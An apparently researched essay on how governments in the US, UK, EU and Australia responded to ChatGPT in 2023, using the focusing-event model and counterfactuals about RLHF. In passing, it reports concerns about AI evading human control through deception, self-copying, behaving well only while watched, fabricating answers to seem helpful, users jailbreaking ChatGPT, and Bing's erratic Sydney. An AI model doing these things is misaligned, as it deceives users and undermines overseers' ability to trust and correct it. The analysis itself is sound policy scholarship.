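| 4 May | White House meeting with chief executives | Mainly other harms |
| 16 May | US Senate hearing | Mainly other harms |
| June | European Parliament's version of the AI Act | Mainly other harms |
| 21 June | Plan for expert forums in the US Senate | Both |
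| 21 July | Voluntary commitments by American companies | Both |
| 30 October | US Executive Order 14110 | Both |
| November | Bletchley summit and declaration | Mainly catastrophic risk |
| 8 December | EU agreement on the AI Act | Both |

The earliest government responses addressed everyday harms. Catastrophic risk became a large part of government plans only in June, after the pause letter and the extinction statement.

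### The first responses to ChatGPT

The most direct evidence that ChatGPT caught a government's attention comes from Australia. In February 2023, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources sent its minister, Ed Husic, a briefing marked "Urgent" that called for a "rapid response" on ChatGPT. Capital Brief's *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government* quotes the briefing from emails the news site obtained under freedom of information law.

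The officials told Husic that the launch of ChatGPT had led to "growing community awareness" of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They said media coverage had focused on job security and whether people could still trust academic qualifications. They were writing for a minister, not voters, so they had less reason than most politicians to make their motives look good.

The officials' reasoning partly fits the wake-up claim. A chatbot became famous, the public and the press took notice, and within three months officials wanted the government to respond. But they mentioned the same harms as the early headlines, none of which was a catastrophe. Their urgency also did not quickly produce a law, and the government was still working out how to regulate the technology when Capital Brief published its article later that year.

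Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in the spring because of privacy concerns. In April, China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI, aimed largely at controlling the content these systems produced for the public. A government could take either step without believing that AI might one day escape human control.

In the United States, ChatGPT's debut "thrust a technological issue onto policymakers" in state governments, according to Pluribus News' *How states responded to AI in 2023*. Most began by trying to understand the technology. Dozens of state lawmakers spent autumn 2023 studying AI in a joint working group and expected to propose laws the following year.

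### The White House meeting and the Senate hearing

The US government already had an AI policy before ChatGPT, much of it about civil rights. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Vice President Kamala Harris later said this work began "before generative AI captured global attention" and dealt with "predictable threats" such as algorithmic discrimination, privacy violations and deepfakes (White House, *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration’s Commitment*, 2023). Also in October 2022, the government restricted China's access to the most advanced computer chips. In February 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order telling agencies to protect the public from algorithms that discriminate.

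Congress had paid less attention to AI before ChatGPT. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had visited Washington for years to explain AI to lawmakers, but usually only a few aides came. After ChatGPT went viral, lawmakers and their staff packed his briefings, the Deccan Herald reported in December 2023. "Everyone has sort of woken up en masse to this technology," Clark said. Anthropic had an interest in influencing these lawmakers and had recently hired two lobbying firms, but Clark's comparison is useful because he had given similar briefings before and after the launch.

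On 4 May 2023 Harris and other senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The White House summary (2023) listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to AP. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) called generative AI the latest in a series of technologies that bring both opportunities and risks, and compared the task ahead to her earlier work against online scams, harassment and breaches of privacy.

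None of these statements mentioned extinction. The closest was the White House's reference to "both the current and potential risks" to individuals, society and national security, which could cover almost any risk. The summary also described the meeting as part of a continuing effort that built on the Blueprint. Even so, officials invited the companies behind the best-known chatbots, and Fortune (2023) reported that worries about falsehoods, copyright and jobs had brought the executives to the White House.

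Twelve days later, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, made one of the clearest official statements supporting the wake-up claim. "A year ago we couldn't have had this hearing," he said, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power, or the atom bomb.

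Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened it with a recording that sounded like him talking about disinformation, privacy and inequality. He then revealed that ChatGPT had written the words and that software trained on his speeches had imitated his voice. When he asked ChatGPT why it chose those themes, it answered that he had a strong record on consumer protection and civil rights. Blumenthal called this apparent reasoning "pretty impressive", then asked the audience to imagine the recording endorsing Vladimir Putin or a Ukrainian surrender instead.

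ChatGPT had behaved well, doing what Blumenthal asked and even flattering him, yet he used the result as a reason to worry. He was thinking about what somebody else could get such a system to write, and politeness to one user doesn't protect against that. He had planned the demonstration to make a point, so it doesn't show how he felt when he first tried a chatbot.

In his opening statement, Blumenthal said that perhaps his "biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would cost millions of people their jobs. He did not mention AI escaping human control. He also said that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake, a reason to act that had nothing to do with chatbots. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down and not to "react to public sentiment".

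Altman was more willing to talk about severe harm than the senators were in their opening remarks. He suggested the government might require licences and tests for AI models above a certain level of ability. His worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" (Roberts, 2023, *US and EU policymakers move to regulate after industry rings alarm bells*).

### Schumer's forums

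Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, announced a legislative push on AI in April 2023, according to CIO Dive. He set out his plan in a speech on 21 June. It would begin with "AI Insight Forums", at which senators would listen to developers, scientists, workers' representatives and critics. He chose this format because he thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for a technology changing so fast.

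The Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* gives Schumer's reasons for the framework in full. He listed "real dangers", including lost jobs, misinformation, new weapons and "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether". He spent much longer on jobs and elections than on loss of control. He proposed ten subjects for the forums, including "Guarding against doomsday scenarios" and another that covered alignment.

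Schumer credited his framework to months of talks with more than 100 developers, executives, researchers, advocates and others, though public interest in ChatGPT may have led him to hold those talks. He did not name ChatGPT, but he said that AI had moved from films and science fiction into people's "day to day lives", which may refer partly to chatbots. He also warned that chatbots could target millions of voters with political messages.

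At the first forum, held behind closed doors in September, Elon Musk warned of risks to civilisation, while Altman talked about using AI to solve problems such as poverty. By early December, Congress had still not passed a law in response, according to the Deccan Herald.

### Promises from the companies

The White House got faster results by asking the companies to make promises. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Deccan Herald that officials at the May meeting had asked the companies to draw up rules for themselves. When Microsoft sent in its suggestions, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, sent them back and told the company to promise more. The final commitments included outside testing, which most of the companies were already doing.

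On 21 July, Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the fact sheet copied in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more had joined by 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

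The commitments dealt with both kinds of risk. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models for several dangers before a major release:

- whether a model could make it easier to develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- whether it could help people find and exploit weaknesses in software
- what it could do when connected to other systems, including whether it could control physical equipment
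- whether it could make copies of itself
- whether it was biased or discriminated against people.

The fourth item is about losing control of AI, because a model that copied itself might be hard to shut down. The companies also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, protect privacy and study AI's effects on society.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the companies' promises about particular models to future models that are more powerful overall than any on the market. It names GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 among the excluded models, so the companies did not promise to test the chatbots that had caught the public's attention. This limit fits the wake-up claim that seeing today's AI makes people worry about tomorrow's, but it also suited the companies, which did not have to withdraw or retest anything they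 were selling.

In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), Biden gave several reasons. He said that social media had shown what powerful technology can do without safeguards, that new technologies could threaten democracy, and that Americans were "seeing" how AI could disrupt jobs and industries. The last reason comes close to saying that people had learned about the danger from their own experience. He called the speed of technological change "an astounding revelation to me". He did not mention ChatGPT or extinction.

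### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which turned some of this into legal duties. It used the Defense Production Act, a law presidents have invoked in wartime and during the pandemic, to demand information from AI companies. The rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", large, versatile models that are, or could easily be made, very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

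Critics of RLHF fear models that deceive their overseers, so this was an unusually explicit official reference to the alignment problem. The next sentence of the definition, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also matters for the reassurance claim because it includes models even if their developers have added safeguards to stop users from exploiting dangerous abilities. A chatbot that refused every request for help with a weapon would still fall under the definition if it was capable of giving that help, so the order did not treat good behaviour as proof that a model was safe.

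Companies had to tell the government about the training of these models, the protection of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department chose other criteria, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if its training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second, so a cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take

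10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days,

to train a model that had to be reported. No model at the time was advanced enough to meet the main threshold, so the order, like the voluntary commitments, looked ahead to stronger systems than the public had used.

At the signing, Biden claimed that the order would make companies "prove that their most powerful systems are safe" before those systems could be used. The reporting rules were weaker, requiring companies to share their test results but not to wait for the government's approval.

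Most of the order deals with other harms. Its opening section mentions fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security, but not extinction. Several of its eight guiding principles are about workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The stated reason for acting is the "rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing".

In his speech, Biden described how fraudsters can imitate someone's voice from a three-second recording. He said he had watched a fake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?" He found the technology "mind-blowing". Blumenthal's demonstration had also used a cloned voice. AI had become tangible to both politicians partly through fake audio and video, which the way a chatbot behaves in conversation does not affect.

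President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

### Britain's change of course

British policy changed more sharply than American policy, and over a shorter time. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount its history in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They are not neutral about the result, because they favour creating a regulator for the most advanced AI.

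In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and that the real risks were "far more mundane". The following year Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but policy did not change immediately. The government's 2021 AI strategy ended with a section proposing future work on catastrophic risks. But in July 2022 the government asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", and to prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new legal burdens.

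On 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that still left AI to existing regulators and told them to regulate its uses rather than the technology itself. The government acknowledged that foundation models, the large and versatile models behind chatbots, might not fit this approach. But it called specific rules for them "premature" because such rules might stifle innovation and discourage people from adopting AI.

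This counts against the simplest version of the wake-up claim. British ministers had seen ChatGPT become one of the most popular products in the world and still decided not to regulate the models behind it. White papers take months to write, though, and officials may have settled most of the text before they had time to react to ChatGPT. Critics in Parliament already thought the policy was out of date. Damian Collins, a Conservative member, cited the pause letter when he argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe.

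The government's position changed over the next ten weeks. On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed disinformation, national security and existential threats, according to Verdict (2023), a trade publication. The executives also argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI, an idea the Lords committee had raised in 2018. In June Sunak announced the summit for that autumn and said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

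Verdict called this a "hasty reversal" and attributed it to discussions among the G7 countries and to the extinction statement. The statement came out on 30 May, six days after Sunak discussed existential threats with the executives, so it can't have started the change. But all three executives signed it, so Sunak had already heard from some of its signatories in private.

The government's priorities for its AI taskforce shifted toward safety during 2023. In the spring it set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to secure "sovereign capabilities" and spread the use of safe and reliable models, mainly for economic growth. After the summer the taskforce had a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new emphasis on safety, and a new leader, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the pause letter. In November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, the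 first government body of its kind, to test advanced AI systems.

The institute's purpose was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, the same danger that Paul Christiano had stressed. The government had evidently shifted its focus from ChatGPT to preparing for later systems.

In a speech at the Royal Society shortly before the summit, Sunak argued that the most advanced models needed outside testing. He said that only the companies that made them were testing them, and even those companies did not fully understand them. He did not want companies "marking their own homework". But he opposed quick regulation, because he doubted that ministers could write sensible laws about a technology they did not fully understand either.

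Officials from 28 countries met in November at Bletchley Park in Britain. They agreed on a declaration that drew attention to the risks of the most advanced AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and called for international cooperation. China, the United States and the EU all endorsed it. The declaration did not commit any country to a specific law, but the countries agreed to meet again, and some governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models.

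British ministers became far more concerned about catastrophe in 2023, but not much more willing to pass laws about it. Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak and presided over the summit, said that nobody, "not even the creators of these systems", knew what the systems would be able to do. He said the urgency came from doubt about whether governments were equipped to deal with the risks. Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, accused Sunak of warning people about dangers that "could end our way of life" and then refusing to hurry.

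### A European law that predated ChatGPT

The European Union had started work on AI long before ChatGPT. In 2018 a group of 52 experts chosen by EU officials began meeting in Brussels, and the next year they published 33 recommendations. People were then mainly talking about driverless cars and facial recognition. In April 2021 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, introduced a 125-page draft AI Act. ChatGPT can't have prompted the draft, because its public release came 19 months later.

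The draft regulated AI according to what people used it for. Companies whose AI helped choose job applicants or school pupils, for example, would have to meet safety requirements. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide sales. The draft mostly did not regulate the underlying models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who advised the Commission, sent back 20 pages of comments. He told the Deccan Herald that the list of high-risk uses "excluded ChatGPT and most AI systems".

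The EU was already correcting this when ChatGPT arrived. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had just agreed to regulate general-purpose AI. Its text was not a response to ChatGPT, although the Council formally adopted it in December 2022, after the launch. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, had also argued beforehand that the law must cover such models. In his view, ChatGPT revealed a "blind spot" in the EU's policy.

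The launch still had a large effect on the debate. Lawmakers and their aides called and texted each other about how to fill the gap. In June 2023 the Parliament approved its own version of the law, which added a requirement that companies supplying general-purpose systems to other businesses give those businesses information about the systems, unless the systems were open source. Chatbots would face transparency requirements, which address confusion or deception more than catastrophe.

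The amendments met strong resistance, and by the autumn the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for general-purpose models because they feared the rules would hurt their own technology companies. Tudorache wanted "to be careful not to underdo it, but not overdo it". Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. It banned some uses of AI, such as recognising emotions in workplaces and schools, and raised the maximum fine to 7% of worldwide revenue, TIME reported.

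The deal also set extra requirements for the most powerful models, including rules on cybersecurity. The initial threshold was 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a tenth of the main reporting threshold in Biden's order, and only a handful of models exceeded it. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the EU singled out these models because a small number of them might dominate the market and pose "systemic risk" through their capabilities. Systemic risk can include catastrophic risk, but the Act still dealt mostly with other harms.

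The EU provides different evidence from Britain, because officials in Brussels had already been writing AI rules for years when ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT made general-purpose models much harder to leave out of those rules.

### Why officials hesitated

Officials who opposed new AI rules in 2023 gave mostly economic reasons. The British white paper warned against stifling innovation, and the three European governments wanted to protect their start-ups. Even Schumer, who was proposing to regulate AI, called innovation the "north star" of his framework. If the reassurance claim applied to governments, the opponents of new rules should have argued that developers had AI under control.

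International rivalry strengthened these arguments. At a meeting in Sweden in May 2023, Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, criticised the EU's plans as harmful to American companies, according to someone who was there. Thierry Breton, a European commissioner, replied that the United States could not dictate European policy. In their lobbying, technology companies warned Europeans about falling behind the United States and Americans about falling behind China. On 25 May Altman said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the new law, but he withdrew the threat the next day.

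The companies came closer than the officials to citing chatbots' good behaviour as a reason for confidence. Altman told the senators that GPT-4 was more likely to answer helpfully and truthfully, and to refuse harmful requests, than any other widely used model of similar ability. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, told the same hearing that AI systems were "within our control today". Both still asked for regulation, though Montgomery wanted it to apply to particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

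Officials may have found such assurances more convincing than they admitted. Congressman Ted Lieu, who hosted Altman and more than 50 fellow lawmakers at a dinner that May, said of himself and his colleagues, "We're not experts." Altman met more than 100 members of Congress in the first half of 2023. Any who left thinking that AI was under control could have got that impression as easily from Altman as from ChatGPT.

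## How much of the 2023 response was due to ChatGPT

Governments acted on AI within months of ChatGPT's release, but they also had other reasons to act. OpenAI released GPT-4, campaigners and companies urged officials to adopt their proposals, and laws that officials had begun drafting years earlier moved forward. Crediting ChatGPT with the response means claiming that governments would have done less, or acted later, without it. Nobody can test this directly, but dates, documents and earlier AI systems that attracted less attention narrow the possibilities.

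### How political scientists explain sudden attention

A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that moves an issue up the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 as part of a model of how governments come to take up an issue. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, explain it, three streams of activity have to meet:

- *Problems.* Many issues compete for officials' attention, and a focusing event can push one of them forward.
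- *Policies.* Somebody has a proposal that officials could adopt as a solution.
- *Politics.* The parties in power, the interest groups and the public mood, as politicians read it, favour action.

When the streams meet, advocates have a short window in which to push their proposal through. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States also attract intense attention but seldom change policy, partly because rival groups promote many competing accounts of the problem.

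Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, "a powerful symbol that catches on" and a policymaker's personal experience. ChatGPT easily qualifies under that definition, since it became a symbol of AI and senators could try it themselves. Birkland (2018), a political scientist who studies disasters, argued that Kingdon's idea was too broad. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or group, and that the public and officials learn of at almost the same time.

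ChatGPT only partly fits this narrower definition. Its release was sudden, and it revealed possible harm to groups such as teachers and copywriters. But the launch did not demonstrate a risk of extinction, and two months later many Americans still had not heard of such products. DeLeo and his co-authors also note that single events seldom open a policy window, which usually opens only after experience accumulates. ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 came out within four months, so officials may have responded to all three releases together.

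### What studies of the launch found

Several researchers have treated ChatGPT as a focusing event. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the two months after its launch. They argue that ChatGPT made AI tangible because anyone could type a request and judge the result. People with programming and mathematics skills tended to join the discussion early and be positive, while people whose jobs depended on writing joined later and were more sceptical.

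The discussion became more critical over those two months mainly because sceptics joined it. Most early enthusiasts did not change their minds. This supports the wake-up claim about salience, but it suggests that worry came much more from people who felt they had something to lose than from users who gradually became frightened by ChatGPT's abilities. However, Twitter's users were not typical of the public, and the researchers had to infer their jobs from their profiles.

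Journalists and politicians also paid far more attention to AI after the launch. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that a group of news outlets went from publishing an average of 132 articles on AI a month to 842. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. Talk of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT came out, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation.

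American legislators emphasised defence, Singaporeans the economy and workers' skills, and Europeans ethical rules, while the Swiss said comparatively little. The same chatbot was available in all four places, so local politics must explain much of the difference. GPT-4's release and the scientists' warnings also came after ChatGPT's release, so a before-and-after comparison can't show which of these events politicians were responding to.

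### Proposals that were waiting

Kingdon's model predicts that people with a finished proposal will present it as the answer to whatever has just caught the public's attention. Wald and King, two policy specialists at Stanford University, did this within three months of ChatGPT's launch. In *ChatGPT shows the U.S. government needs to step up on AI* (2023), they described "a public awakening" and urged Congress to spend $2.6 billion over six years on computing power and data for academic researchers. A task force set up under a 2020 law had already drawn up the plan for reasons unrelated to chatbots, mainly to let universities compete with large technology companies.

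The gap in the EU's AI Act has a similar history. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, told EU officials that their draft did not address general-purpose AI. The institute recalled this warning in a Tech Policy Press essay, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, and credited ChatGPT with making the problem "politically impossible to ignore". The institute has an interest in showing that it was right early, but its account agrees with that of Dragoş Tudorache, who before ChatGPT's launch had also wanted the Act to cover such models.

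According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Gabriele Mazzini, the main drafter of the Act at the European Commission, blames the timing of ChatGPT's release for some of the law's faults. The member states were a week from finalising their text when ChatGPT appeared, and he says it created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged apocalyptic scenarios. Mazzini and the institute disagree about whether the result was good, but both think ChatGPT changed the politics of a law that already existed in draft.

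Governments had fewer finished proposals for catastrophic risk. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, suggests that when an event creates an opportunity to make policy and no worked-out solution is available, policymakers improvise one, such as a general rule of caution. The White House's request that companies write their own rules looks like an example. So does the British summit, although a parliamentary committee had proposed something similar in 2018.

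### Other explanations for the timing

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, too late to have caused the first responses, such as the Australian briefing and Wald and King's article, both from February. It is a more plausible cause of the later responses, which dealt with catastrophe. GPT-4 was the pause letter's main evidence, and every government measure that gave catastrophic risk a prominent place came after its release. Yet Britain's relaxed white paper came out two weeks after GPT-4, and ministers changed course only in May and June, so neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 seems to have been enough by itself to change British policy.

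Organised advocacy is harder to separate from ChatGPT because it was partly a response to the chatbot. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that natural disasters and industrial accidents can lead interest groups to mobilise. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes the same pattern after ChatGPT. Policy organisations worried about the most advanced AI saw an opportunity and worked hard to use it, though Leicht thinks it proved too small for their ambitions. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers from before and after the launch, and its preliminary finding was that academics, not politicians, were leading the debate.

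These groups had been making their case for years with little effect on governments, which suggests that they needed something like ChatGPT. But somebody also had to propose specific measures, such as testing whether models can copy themselves, which a minister wouldn't think of just from seeing an impressive chatbot. If a measure required both a public shock and a group with a plan, removing either would have prevented it, so it makes no sense to attribute 60% of it to ChatGPT and 40% to advocacy.

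*Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) applies Kingdon's model and concludes that large technology companies used the excitement over generative AI to gain influence over policy. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), Khanal and colleagues describe companies that are active in all three streams at once. OpenAI, for example, released the product that alarmed people, suggested licences as a solution and sent its chief executive to meet members of Congress.

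Lobbying explains the form of the measures better than their timing. Companies got promises that applied only to future models, and some European governments defended their own AI firms. But the White House invited the executives after ChatGPT had made them famous. Before then, only a few aides had attended briefings by Jack Clark of Anthropic.

Policy work that began before ChatGPT explains much of what governments did about everyday harms. *Looking through a policy window* examined 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government collected between 2016 and 2020, and found very little discussion of focusing events in them. American states considered more than 150 pieces of legislation on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022, according to *How new issues become polarized* (2026). Other technologies had also made people aware of AI's dangers. *The future of AI politics, policy, and business*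 (Best, Robles and Mallinson, 2024) mentions self-driving cars and police misidentifying suspects with facial recognition. Governments would probably have kept passing laws on hiring software or facial recognition even if ChatGPT had never existed.

### Why earlier systems attracted less attention

Governments did not respond to GPT-3 in 2020, which suggests that impressive AI alone is not enough to move them. The table compares GPT-3 with three later language models.

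| System | Who could easily use it | Answered ordinary requests well | Mostly avoided offensive output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Developers | No | No |
| InstructGPT (January 2022) | Developers | Yes | Partly |
| Galactica (November 2022) | The public, for a few days | Partly | No |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | The public | Yes | Yes |

Only ChatGPT combined good behaviour, a free chat window and a better base model. InstructGPT is the most informative comparison because it already followed instructions, yet the public hardly noticed it. Good behaviour was therefore not enough without a free chat window, although the better base model probably helped too.

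Image generators also reached the public in 2022, but OpenAI's DALL·E, which makes pictures from written descriptions, caused much less discussion than ChatGPT. Rauchfleisch and his colleagues offer three likely reasons. More jobs involve writing than making pictures. People find it harder to tell AI text from human text than to recognise an AI image. And Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI brought ChatGPT's abilities into widely used products and made the technology look respectable to businesses. The researchers did not test these explanations, but all three concern what ChatGPT could do and where people could use it, rather than how well it behaved.

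### If the first public chatbot had been GPT-4

Paul Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had kept its chatbot private until GPT-4 was ready, the public's surprise would have come only about three and a half months later. Coverage rose from 132 to 842 articles a month, an increase of 710. If GPT-4 had caused the same jump, ChatGPT would account for only roughly 3.5 × 710 ≈ 2,500 extra articles in those outlets, and the rest would have appeared anyway. If GPT-4 had gone only to developers, ChatGPT might account for nearly all of the increase.

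A delay matters more to governments than to newspapers because governments work to timetables. Rishi Sunak discussed existential threats with AI executives almost six months after ChatGPT's launch. If he had met them the same length of time after GPT-4's release, the meeting would have been in September 2023, too late to organise a summit for November. The European Parliament did not vote on its version of the AI Act until June, and some of its members already wanted to cover general-purpose models, so it would probably still have covered them, but in more of a hurry.

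### If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only on examples

Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had about the same impact if OpenAI had trained it only on example conversations, without RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success.

Christiano pointed to two otherwise similar OpenAI models from 2022, only one of which the company had trained with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference in quality. Habryka replied that example conversations would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over what the chatbot said, especially on controversial subjects. Christiano thought that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker.

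Other participants suggested how both men could be right. One guessed that a journalist or an investor would have found a chatbot trained by cruder methods just as impressive. The commenter who thought RLHF's main advantage was preventing bad answers added that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well they can prevent such answers. If both comments are correct, RLHF did little to impress ChatGPT's users but may have made OpenAI more willing to release it.

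Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically soon after its release in February 2023, which suggests that a company under enough pressure may release a less polished product. But much of the pressure on Microsoft came from ChatGPT's success. Christiano estimated the effect of RLHF research in days or weeks. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, and he did not think hastening "a ChatGPT-style wakeup by a week" did major harm.

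This comparison tests one training method and provides little evidence about politeness in general. The human-written example conversations were polite, so a chatbot that imitated them would usually have been polite too.

### If ChatGPT had been capable but offensive

Politeness matters more if the comparison is with a ChatGPT that was just as clever but regularly insulted people. Such a chatbot might have alarmed each user more, but it would probably have had fewer users. To use invented numbers, if a polite chatbot reached 100 million people and seriously worried 5% of them, it would worry 5 million. An offensive chatbot withdrawn after reaching 4 million people could not worry as many, even if it frightened every user.

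News stories about an offensive chatbot might more than make up for the people who never used it, but Galactica got only a few days of bad publicity and did not lead to a summit. Michael Nielsen's guess that an ill-mannered ChatGPT would have kept AI off the front pages is plausible if its maker could simply switch it off. It is less plausible if the chatbot was so useful that people kept using it despite the insults, and no company had released one like that by the end of 2022.

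An offensive chatbot might also have drawn attention to content moderation. Officials who read transcripts full of slurs would probably have asked for better filters, as they had asked social media companies to remove harmful posts. The senators and ministers of 2023 instead worried about what people could do with a system that worked well, and some went on to worry about what a stronger system could do on its own.

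ChatGPT therefore attracted attention mostly because it was useful and easy to access. This is consistent with the reasons officials gave for acting, which did not include chatbots' politeness. Politeness helped earlier, by making it safe for OpenAI to offer the chatbot to everyone and keep it online. If cruder training would have made ChatGPT nearly as polite, as Christiano believed, then RLHF itself probably changed when the public took notice by months at most. If no method could have made chatbots polite, the outcome would have differed much more, because the public might not have had a capable chatbot to react to in 2023.

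## How people reacted when AI systems misbehaved

If well-behaved chatbots make people believe that AI is under control, visible misbehaviour should make them doubt it. Visible misbehaviour means conduct that an ordinary observer can see is hostile, deceptive or against instructions. Several well-known cases have occurred since ChatGPT came out. Testing the reassurance claim requires comparing a polite chatbot with a rude one of similar ability, and these cases come closer to that comparison than ordinary polls do.

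The effect of misbehavior on people's views of AI risk should depend on how they explain what went wrong. Someone who reads that a chatbot has threatened somebody has a reason to worry about more powerful systems if she concludes that nobody knows how to control AI. She has much less reason to worry about them if she blames a careless company or a user who provoked the chatbot.

### ChatGPT's lapses in its first weeks

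ChatGPT was usually polite to people who used it normally, but users who tried to make it break its rules soon found thousands of ways. In December 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, argued that these lapses should worry even people who don't care whether a chatbot says something racist. OpenAI badly wanted to prevent such output and had used some of the best methods available, but still failed. Alexander took this as proof that the leading AI companies could not control their systems.

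Alexander thought RLHF removes bad behaviour only gradually. Redwood Research had needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve the rate at which a story-writing model produced violence. He guessed that another 6,000 might halve the rate again without ever bringing it to zero. If a chatbot started out misbehaving in 1 of every 100 conversations (an invented figure), getting that below one in a million at that pace would take 14 halvings, or 84,000 examples. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still misbehave in about 60 of them.

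He also pointed out that raters want answers to be helpful, true and inoffensive, and that these aims conflict. When ChatGPT didn't have an answer, it sometimes made one up to seem helpful. It also avoided stating that men are taller than women on average, apparently because the question sounded potentially offensive. His last worry was that smarter systems could behave well only while people were watching.

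Alexander expected OpenAI to fix its embarrassing lapses well enough for everyday use. Later users would then see much less of the evidence that had alarmed him.

Users were trying to cause many of the lapses Alexander described, so those lapses are weak evidence about AI acting on its own. They better support his narrower point that a company could want a certain behaviour very much and still not get it reliably. Alexander had followed debates about AI risk for years, and he wrote that ChatGPT was more or less what he had expected. Most people had not seen the lapses or had no theory of AI risk to relate them to. Pew's December 2022 poll found almost no rise in concern about AI.

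### Sydney

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, and users soon discovered that the chatbot's internal name was Sydney. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) gives a timeline of the coverage. A week after the announcement, the technology site Ars Technica reported in a headline that the chatbot "loses its mind" when shown one of the site's articles. Two days later, The New York Times published its columnist's unsettling conversation with the chatbot.

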